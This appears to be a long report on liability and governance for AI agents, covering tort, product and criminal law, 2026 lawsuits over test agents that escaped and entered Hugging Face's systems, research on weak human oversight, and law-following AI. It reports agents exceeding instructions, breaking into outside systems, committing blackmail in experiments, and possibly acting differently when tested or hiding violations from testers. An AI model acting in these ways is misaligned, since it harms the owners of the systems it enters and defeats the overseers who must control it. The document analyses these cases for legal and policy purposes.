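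An otherwise strong claim can fail because of the type of loss. Negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses, which are those that do not result from injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 against businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from a Los Angeles suburb. A company that spends a million dollars investigating an intrusion that left its data and machines intact could face the same objection.

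### California's bar on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes one defense to these claims. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the firm that trained the model to the business that ran the agent.

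The new rule does not by itself make anyone liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another legal wrong. The rule, now in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else shares the fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The bar on blaming the machine may be narrower than it looks. A developer cannot argue that the agent, not the developer, broke in. But it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the break-in, using much the same evidence about the agent's unexpected behaviour. The bar is more useful against a defendant whose only argument is that the machine made the decision.

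### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability avoids most disputes about care, because the defendant must pay even if it was careful. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. They can point in different directions for the same test of an AI agent:

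| Factor | Reason to impose strict liability | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Developers reduce safeguards to test whether a model can attack computers | The risk per test may be low |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | An agent could enter a hospital's systems | The agents that entered Hugging Face reached little customer data |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Well-funded developers have failed to contain agents | Better isolation might have worked |
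| The activity is not in common usage | Few firms test models this powerful | Many firms use agents |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | The test environment had a path to the internet | Software has no neighbourhood in the ordinary sense |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Strangers bear the risk without consenting | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities before release |

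Another article on Mondaq treats the six factors as elements a claimant must prove, and concludes that the 2026 incidents clearly satisfy them all. That is too confident, because judges weigh the factors against one another, and a claimant can win without all six or lose with several in its favour.

The third factor creates a dilemma for claimants. To prove negligence, a claimant argues that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, but to obtain strict liability, it argues that even reasonable safeguards cannot eliminate the risk. A lawyer can plead both in the alternative, but evidence for one weakens the other. The Mondaq article cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute to support strict liability. In those tests, agents exceeded their instructions although the test environment worked as intended. California, by contrast, emphasises a flawed environment and poor oversight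 in its complaint.

Strict liability is therefore most useful where the assumption that AI systems are observable, controllable tools is weakest. If people cannot make an advanced agent safe by taking care, its developer would pay for the harm it causes, as a tiger's keeper does. Courts would still attribute the harm to a person, but without assuming that the person could have prevented it.

### Product liability in the United States and Europe

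Product liability fits the test poorly. The second Mondaq article rejects it because Hugging Face was not using a product it had bought or relied on. This is a weak reason in California, where bystanders have been able to sue since 1969. The bigger difficulty is that the developer has not yet sold or supplied an experimental model that is on its own computers.

A European claimant would face the same difficulty, because the EU's new product liability directive applies only to products that firms have placed on the market or put into service, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive covers only damage to natural persons, so a company like Hugging Face cannot claim under it. It also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

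The directive is much stronger when a consumer buys the agent. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) shows that the directive's definition of a product includes AI systems and software that runs on the seller's servers. A family might, for example, subscribe to a household assistant that learns from their habits for three months and then deletes their only copies of ten years of photographs.

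- **Damage.** The family can claim for the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of private data.
- **Defect.** The assistant is defective if it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.
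- **Evidence.** Once the family has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. The presumption for technically complex cases may help the family too.

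The manufacturer could argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the assistant. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, as will usually be true when it hosts the model. These rules help a family that cannot observe why the assistant failed, because they require the better-informed party to produce the evidence or lose the case.

Claimants will sue under national laws, which member states must bring into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. These laws will differ somewhat. For instance, the directive lets states restrict the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

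The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. If an escaped agent enters a European company's systems, the company must therefore rely on ordinary national law, without either directive's help in proving its claim.

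### Crimes that require a guilty mind

Criminal law is the hardest area of law to apply to the escaped agent. The main offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to access a computer knowingly or intentionally without authorisation. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access and to know at the time that it is unauthorised. The Mondaq commentary on the escape concludes that the UK act will not apply to the agent, which is neither a person nor legally capable of intention.

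Both statutes still apply to people who use agents. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank is as guilty as someone who uses any other hacking program. The gap arises when a developer runs a test that was meant to be contained and the agent breaks into a stranger's system, because nobody at the firm intended to enter it.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has said logs show the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. This supports holding companies liable under civil law, but it does little to prove a crime, because someone who tells an agent to solve a test problem has not told it to break into another company, even if the agent breaks in to solve the problem.

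Les Leopold, writing for Common Dreams, wants prosecutors to test the existing law in court and legislators to amend it where it falls short. He expects executives to act faster if they risk prison. The law does have a gap, but lawmakers could close it with ordinary legislation, without treating software as having a guilty mind. Britain already convicts organisations of corporate manslaughter when a gross failure in how they manage their activities causes a death, even if nobody intended it. A similar offence could cover grossly careless testing of AI agents.

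### Proof of what happened

To bring a civil claim, a victim still has to know that something happened and whose agent did it. The Mondaq article on strict liability notes that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and that two of them knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them months later. Without that notice, those two would not have known whom to sue.

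The developer holds most of the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of lost control but told investigators of more than 80. These figures do not refer to successful attacks, and no court has examined them yet. If they are right, the public knew about at most a third of the cases. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information. Unlike an attorney general, a small business usually cannot spend years in court fighting for more.

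Liability therefore depends on observability more than the comparison with tigers suggests. A mauled neighbour knows what happened and who owns the tiger. But an AI agent may leave few traces a victim can interpret, and if several firms' agents were active at the time, the victim may not know which one did the damage. Logging and incident reports help make liability work, so liability would be weaker in a state that relied on it alone.

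Opacity is a poor excuse for the developer in these disputes. The developer decided how to train the model, what to record and which systems to connect it to. If it chose to run a model whose actions it could not explain, it should bear the consequences, as the directive's preamble and presumptions imply. This reply is strongest where a more transparent option existed, such as keeping complete logs or using a simpler program for the same task.

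This view is less complete if no developer knows how to make a model that is both highly capable and transparent. A developer can then choose only whether to build a highly capable model at all. Making the developer pay for the harm is still fair, but the threat of having to pay will not lead it to a transparent design if none exists.

### Harm too large to compensate

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of what it can lose. In a hypothetical case, a firm worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, which is 1% of its value. If it considered only its finances, the firm would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk.

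Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because insurers pay part of the damage and demand precautions in return. But no payment compensates people who have died, and insurance may not cover the worst cases. In a lawsuit, several nonprofits cite Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 with the US securities regulator. Anthropic warned in that filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

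This is the view's most serious limit. Compensation works for harms like the intrusion at Hugging Face, which left a solvent victim and a solvent defendant. But the law has to act before a catastrophe, through injunctions, licences or safety rules, which again require someone to judge whether people can control the system.

### Where the inquiries and lawsuits stand

The FTC disclosed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that in mid-October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Infobae adds that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. By early November, the FTC had brought no case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

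Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on California's computer fraud statute and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST must show an injury of its own. LASST says it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and a court may decide the case on the question of injury before it considers any question about AI.

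Florida's attorney general, who had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, has cited the intrusions in asking for an injunction. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that he wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. At least eight states are suing the company over ChatGPT, but those cases mainly concern what the chatbot tells its users.

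California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The state wants a court to order safer practices and take away profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. Even so, the orders are likely to matter more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new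 lawsuit*.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. The nonprofits cite California's bar on blaming the machine, but they want much more than payment for damage. They asked the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying models more capable than their current best. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* quotes their claim that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

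The nonprofits and California both hold developers responsible, but they allege different facts. California alleges that OpenAI neglected safeguards it could have used, a claim that treats the company's agents as dangerous but controllable tools. The nonprofits allege that adequate safeguards do not exist and conclude that the companies must stop. In mid-November, both cases were still at the allegation stage.

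## The view that human oversight already fails with ordinary AI

In its complaint, California blames OpenAI for poor oversight, which implies that better oversight would have helped. Many psychologists and legal scholars doubt that oversight helps as much as lawmakers expect. In their view, the tool assumption was unsound before anyone built an advanced model, because it relies on people to notice a machine's errors and correct them in time. Decades of research on autopilots, alarms and scoring software suggest that people often fail to do this.

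Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress an official's discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that a person overseeing an algorithm catches its errors. After reviewing the research, Green concluded that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms reliably.

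### Automation bias

Automation bias is the over-reliance that overseers are meant to guard against under Article 14. It causes people to miss problems because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission).

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which reports one of the experiments Green relies on, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people missed events. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but imperfect. Both groups had accurate gauges, but when the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

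Experience does not eliminate the problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites error rates of about 55% among professional pilots in simulators without naming the study. The figure matches a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues with a small sample of 25 airline pilots.

Errors of commission can be just as striking, though writers sometimes exaggerate them. In a simulated fire staged by Robinette and colleagues (2016), all 26 participants in the main test followed a robot, but only half had seen it perform badly beforehand. The robot pointed to a blocked room only in a small follow-up, where some participants ignored it. Htin overstates these results in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, which describes every participant following a previously malfunctioning robot towards a blocked exit.

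Police in London showed a milder version of the same bias outside the laboratory. Fussey and Murray observed trials of live facial recognition in which the software produced 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but only eight proved correct, so, as Green notes, the officers believed the software about three times as often as it was right. They rejected the other 16 matches, and 14 of the matches they accepted proved wrong after they had stopped the person. If all the rejected matches were wrong, the officers still caught roughly half of the known errors.

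### Loss of awareness and skill

People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention. Their ability to spot anomalies declines during passive monitoring, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They may also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. For example, a pilot who has been watching an autopilot may have to work out the plane's speed, position and thrust in the few seconds after it fails, while a pilot flying by hand would already know them.

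Htin blames this for the loss of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice the abnormal engine readings for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive.

Skill decay is a slower problem. An overseer needs to be able to do a task to judge how well a machine does it, but relying on the machine takes away the practice that maintains this ability. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any. The lawyer may become less able to notice when a clause is missing.

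Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill decay among experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun using AI to highlight polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

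This was an observational study, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, which is only one of the skills they need to supervise the software. But the drop appeared within months, among doctors who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies.

### Why a more accurate system is harder to supervise

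An overseer who sees a system succeed hundreds of times has good reason to trust it and little practice at recognising its failures. The errors that remain may also be subtle. Even an overseer whose attention never wavers will sometimes reverse a correct decision, and these mistakes offset some of the benefit of the errors she corrects.

Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. Let *e* be the share it gets wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the overseer reverses, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she reverses by mistake. The share of errors she removes, after subtracting those she adds, is:

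*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a human reviewer reverses half of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she fixes 50 errors and creates 18. If a better system gets only 10 wrong, she fixes five and creates about 20. She is as competent as before, but she now makes the results worse. To avoid that, she could reverse no more than about one in 200 correct decisions.

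Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, though the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations). Together they tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of collaboration, and in some of them the person was not a supervisor in the legal sense.

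The same analysis found that people with AI did better than people without it. Officials who replace unaided judgement with an algorithm and a reviewer may therefore still make better decisions, but the improvement would not show that the reviewer was the reason.

The World Economic Forum article calls the decline of oversight as systems improve a paradox, but this decline does not mean that better systems cause more harm overall. In the example above, the better system makes 10 errors without supervision, while 68 of the worse system's errors remain even with supervision. The calculation treats all errors as equal, but an overseer who prevents one fatal radiation dose may be worth having even if she delays 20 safe treatments.

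### Adding a person without redesigning the system

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price say they think lawmakers ask the wrong question when they compare people with machines. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software is fast but inflexible and that people are flexible but slow, and adds a person to get the strengths of both. The result may combine their weaknesses instead, for example if the software leaves the person too little time to use judgement.

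Their main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core. One instrument showed that an open valve was closed, and none measured whether water covered the core. The operators' actions look like human error, but more careful operators would have had the same misleading information.

Similarly, Boeing at first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight controls. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about those controls, so the training materials left out information the pilots needed. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the interface, the training and the organisation around them.

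Green adds that requiring oversight can make a bad algorithm acceptable to the public and the courts. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin let judges use risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remain free to disregard them. But in several US jurisdictions, judges have often used a similar freedom to detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended for release. Some were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Whether more detention is a mistake depends partly on how one weighs liberty against risk, but the racial difference is hard to defend.

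Green therefore wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. But people may belong in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for them, including giving reasons and protecting the dignity of those affected. For example, a defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear her even if the judge predicts reoffending no better than the software.

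### The overseer as a liability shield

A person who cannot prevent harm can still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the crash from the official investigation. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its system detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her and alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about a person's reaction time. But the driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any alert.

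Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that the company escaped all legal liability, but Htin reports that it settled with the victim's family. Uber therefore paid something, though no court decided how far its design and safety culture were at fault.

Companies can also prepare this defence in advance. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains how a manufacturer can require constant supervision in its manual, refer to the manual in its warranty and liability terms, and then cite the customer's lapse when something goes wrong. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times, even when using the Full Self-Driving feature. Tschider found that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits over crashes mainly by arguing that the driver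 should have corrected the car.

This defence has limits. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash, although the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The verdict suggests that warnings protect companies less than Tschider feared, at least when jurors think the company encouraged drivers to trust the car too much.

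California bars developers from blaming their AI agents, but developers can still deflect liability onto the person who was supposed to be watching the agent. The rule may even encourage this, because a developer that cannot blame its agent has more reason to blame the overseer.

Negligence law could hold the overseer to a standard that nobody can meet. Under American judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Htin applies this to software that detects tumours from patterns doctors cannot see. Doctors could not verify such a result by eye, however hard they tried, so requiring that precaution makes little sense. Htin would shift the duty to the hospital, which should design the work around what doctors can do, and to the developer, which should show that its product can be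 supervised. The hospital could also check the result with a biopsy instead of relying only on the doctor's eyesight.

### Three ways to involve a person

"Human oversight" covers very different arrangements. Chiodo and colleagues classify them using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source for an answer. Here the source is a person, and a question counts only if the answer can change the final output. The option of stopping the program does not count.

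| Arrangement | Real questions | Mathematical counterpart | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function: the program determines the output by itself | Let the program finish or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Many-one reduction: the answer to one question is the output | Make the final choice from what the program presents |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | Turing reduction: the program can use each answer to decide what to ask next | Change the course of the work while it is under way |

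For the recruitment agent described earlier, a stop button alone would be trivial monitoring. The employee could prevent harm but not improve a bad shortlist. With an endpoint action, she would choose whom to interview from the agent's shortlist, but she would never see a good candidate it had left out. In an involved interaction, the agent might ask her whether a foreign nursing qualification counts before it scores anyone, and use her answer to decide what to ask next. She could then correct a misunderstanding before it affected hundreds of people.

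The number of questions is a poor measure of their quality. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ options, or about a million, which no person could make. A human who acts only at the endpoint can also have little influence in practice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

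The paper's classification of the Uber car as trivial monitoring is debatable, because the driver could steer as well as stop. "Trivial" also describes a person's influence on the computation, but stopping a dangerous machine is often the most valuable thing an overseer can do.

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least an endpoint action where the stakes are high, and ideally an involved interaction. They acknowledge that the more often a person and a program respond to each other, the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused a failure. They call this trade-off unavoidable but argue for it only informally. They also do not test whether more involvement improves decisions. It might not when the program is usually right, because the person then has more correct outputs to reverse by mistake than wrong ones to fix.

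### When oversight works

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these failures involve people who lacked information, authority or time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out five conditions for effective oversight. Applied to the Uber driver, they show where the arrangement failed:

- **Available information.** The road was visible, but the system did not tell the driver that it was struggling to classify something ahead.
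- **Detection.** She had to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do, and she was looking away.
- **Interpretation.** Even if she had seen the pedestrian, she would have had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself.
- **Capability.** She had the authority and the controls to intervene.
- **Feasibility.** She could have intervened if she had been watching the road, but not in the 0.2 seconds after the alert.

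Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers, so that one tired person doesn't have to catch every error. A radiologist corrects individual scans, a developer can look for errors that show up only across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the software.

There is little evidence that these conditions help. Gaube and colleagues applied a planning template based on their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether anyone caught more errors after using the template.

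The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They also had their own information about each family, which fits the first condition. This is one observational study of one office, so it shows that such oversight is possible but not how often it happens.

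Some of the simplest remedies have done poorly in experiments. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the kind of warning about an algorithm's limits that Wisconsin requires for sentencing scores, and found that it had little effect. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not protect people from incorrect AI advice in a hiring task. Both results raise doubts about Article 14, which relies partly on awareness of automation bias and on tools for interpreting output.

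A more promising approach is to change when people exercise their judgment. Htin suggests that judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score, and then reconcile any difference. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose bringing in human experts only when someone appeals against an algorithm's decision. This would reserve the experts' time for disputed cases, and the person affected often knows something the algorithm missed. But Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm may be done before anyone reviews the decision.

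### An old failure made worse

On this view, advanced models make the problem worse. An agent acts faster than the software in these studies, leaving less time to intervene. It also does a wider range of work, so an overseer can lose several skills at once, and it may answer questions more accurately than she can. The World Economic Forum article cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65% and the best model of 2026 about 94%. An expert who checks that model's answers from memory would probably overrule more correct answers than incorrect ones.

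Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for groups of interacting agents, and that developers may need to set limits on such systems before anyone uses them. They therefore concede much of the argument against relying on a human supervisor, but still allow for control by other means.

Aviation shows how much those other means can achieve. Airline pilots are as prone to automation bias as anyone, yet flying is very safe because engineers understand the aircraft, regulators test it, and investigators use each crash to improve the next design. The comparison is less reassuring for advanced models, because their developers understand them less well and because, unlike an autopilot, they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

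## The view that autonomous agents need new legal duties and institutions

If human supervisors often miss a machine's errors, lawmakers can try to govern the machine more directly. Several legal scholars think this will become necessary because the user of an AI agent chooses only the goal and leaves the means to the agent. If the agent does damage in a way its user neither chose nor knew about, a law that applies only to users comes too late. These scholars would give agents their own legal duties, or create institutions that can identify agents and exclude them from markets.

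In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt describes a founder who leaves three AI agents to work on a start-up unsupervised. One collects market data from websites and may breach their terms of service. Another searches patents for ideas and may infringe someone's intellectual property. A third prepares forecasts for investors and may produce figures that would amount to fraud if a person had written them. Whatever their legal status, these agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, so Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law.

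Agents will also use the law themselves. The research agent might buy data under a contract and seek a refund if the seller delivers nothing. It cannot sue because it is not a legal person, but it could ask a human for help. Several websites already let agents hire people.

Finally, Kolt expects agents to produce and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. An agent that helps write cryptocurrency rules could make them lenient towards itself and other agents. Because only a few companies make the best models, an agent that drafts a law and an agent that interprets it may have the same biases.

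In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find a related problem in the AI Act and in British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services. These rules assume that a regulated firm's staff know and can control the risks of what they do. But a bank that uses an agent may know little about the model's weaknesses, which is the many-hands problem that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and extend regulation to its suppliers.

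### Why checks may weaken as agents improve

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who obeys only to avoid punishment. A regulator could try to deter AI agents in the same way, by threatening to disable them, confiscate their assets or delete them. Kolt doubts that this will work for very capable agents. Companies have little commercial reason to build agents that a regulator can easily punish, and people may be unable to disable an agent that outperforms them. Even if they can, the threat may not influence an agent whose motivations differ from those of people and corporations.

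Kolt finds a possible alternative in the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart observed that many people take an "internal point of view" towards law, using its rules as standards for their own conduct rather than merely calculating the risk of punishment. An agent built to do the same might obey the law even when nobody was watching, but a regulator would have to distinguish it from an agent that behaves well only when it is being watched.

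Researchers already test whether agents commit insider trading, deceive customers or violate copyright, and in some cases telling an agent to obey the law improves the results. A more capable agent could commit only violations that its testers would not recognise. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kolt suggests using advanced AI systems to check one another, although the systems doing the checking would also need to be checked.

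His argument is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. He assumes that agents will improve at hiding violations faster than testers improve at finding them, which is plausible but not inevitable.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

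Their main concern is government. An official who receives an unlawful order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that does what its user wants has neither reason to refuse. Because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, it is better to prevent abuses than to rely on suing afterwards. Designing agents to follow the law could also help in private business, for example when a harmless instruction leads an agent to commit a crime its user never intended.

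Under this proposal, an agent would have legal duties without being a legal person, so it could break the law but would have no rights. A simpler version requires people to design agents that avoid whatever would be illegal if a person did it. Kolt notes that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI already describe some risks in these terms.

Earlier scholars imagined that programmers would have to translate statutes into computer code. Language models can read statutes directly, and their performance on legal tasks has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They also argue that law is a better guide for agents than morality because it has authoritative texts, democratic origins and courts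 that settle disputes. But a high score on legal reasoning tasks shows only that a model can work out what the law requires, not that it will comply.

A regulator would start with high-risk uses. A tax authority, for example, could not deploy an agent until an examiner certified that the agent met a set standard of legal compliance. For less dangerous uses, the regulator might only require developers to disclose their safeguards or test results.

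Suppose the certified agent then searches private records without legal authority. A court could declare the resulting tax decision void, and the developer or the authority might have to pay damages. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) shows how the agent could face consequences too. In Spain, investment funds and communities of property owners can hold separate assets and be sued without being legal persons. Britain's authorised unit trusts work in a similar way. An agent could likewise have a fund from which a court collects fines. A regulator could suspend the agent's licence to use computing power or place the agent under an outside administrator. Any major retraining would require a new review.

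The proposal depends on the examiner judging the agent correctly. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) themselves consider it essential to verify, before governments give agents power, that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. Because the proposal is meant to protect people when nobody is supervising the agent, the examiner must know how the agent will behave unsupervised. That requires much of the observability that the proposal was supposed to replace.

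Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while people are evaluating it and stops once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which agents committed blackmail, sometimes despite explicit prohibitions. Her remedies are mostly ordinary methods of observation and control: a test that compares an agent's legal compliance across situations, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring and restrictions after deployment.

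The proposal could be useful even if verification is imperfect. A clear legal prohibition gives testers something more definite to check than a vague instruction to behave well. An agent that refuses 95 of 100 unlawful orders is safer than one that refuses none, provided officials do not remove other safeguards because they trust it.

Too much obedience to the law also causes problems. Participants at the workshop pointed out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An agent might learn from crime statistics that men commit more violence than women, and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. Lawmakers would have to decide which laws an agent must follow strictly and how it should interpret unclear ones.

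### Registers of models and agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is less concerned with what the rules should be than with whether governments know enough to write them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers who wanted to deploy such a model in the country would have to tell the government:

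- how much computing power and data they used to train it, and how many parameters it has;
- what the training data was and where it came from;
- what tests they carried out, and what they know about the model's abilities and risks.

The government would keep this information confidential, and developers would not have to pass any particular test. On the first day, officials would therefore collect disclosures, check that they were complete, and compare findings across companies.

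Commercial buyers would have to check a model's registration, much as employers check that an applicant may work in the country. Software might do this each time a buyer's system called the model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, the government could suspend the affected registrations, and buyers would have to stop using those models.

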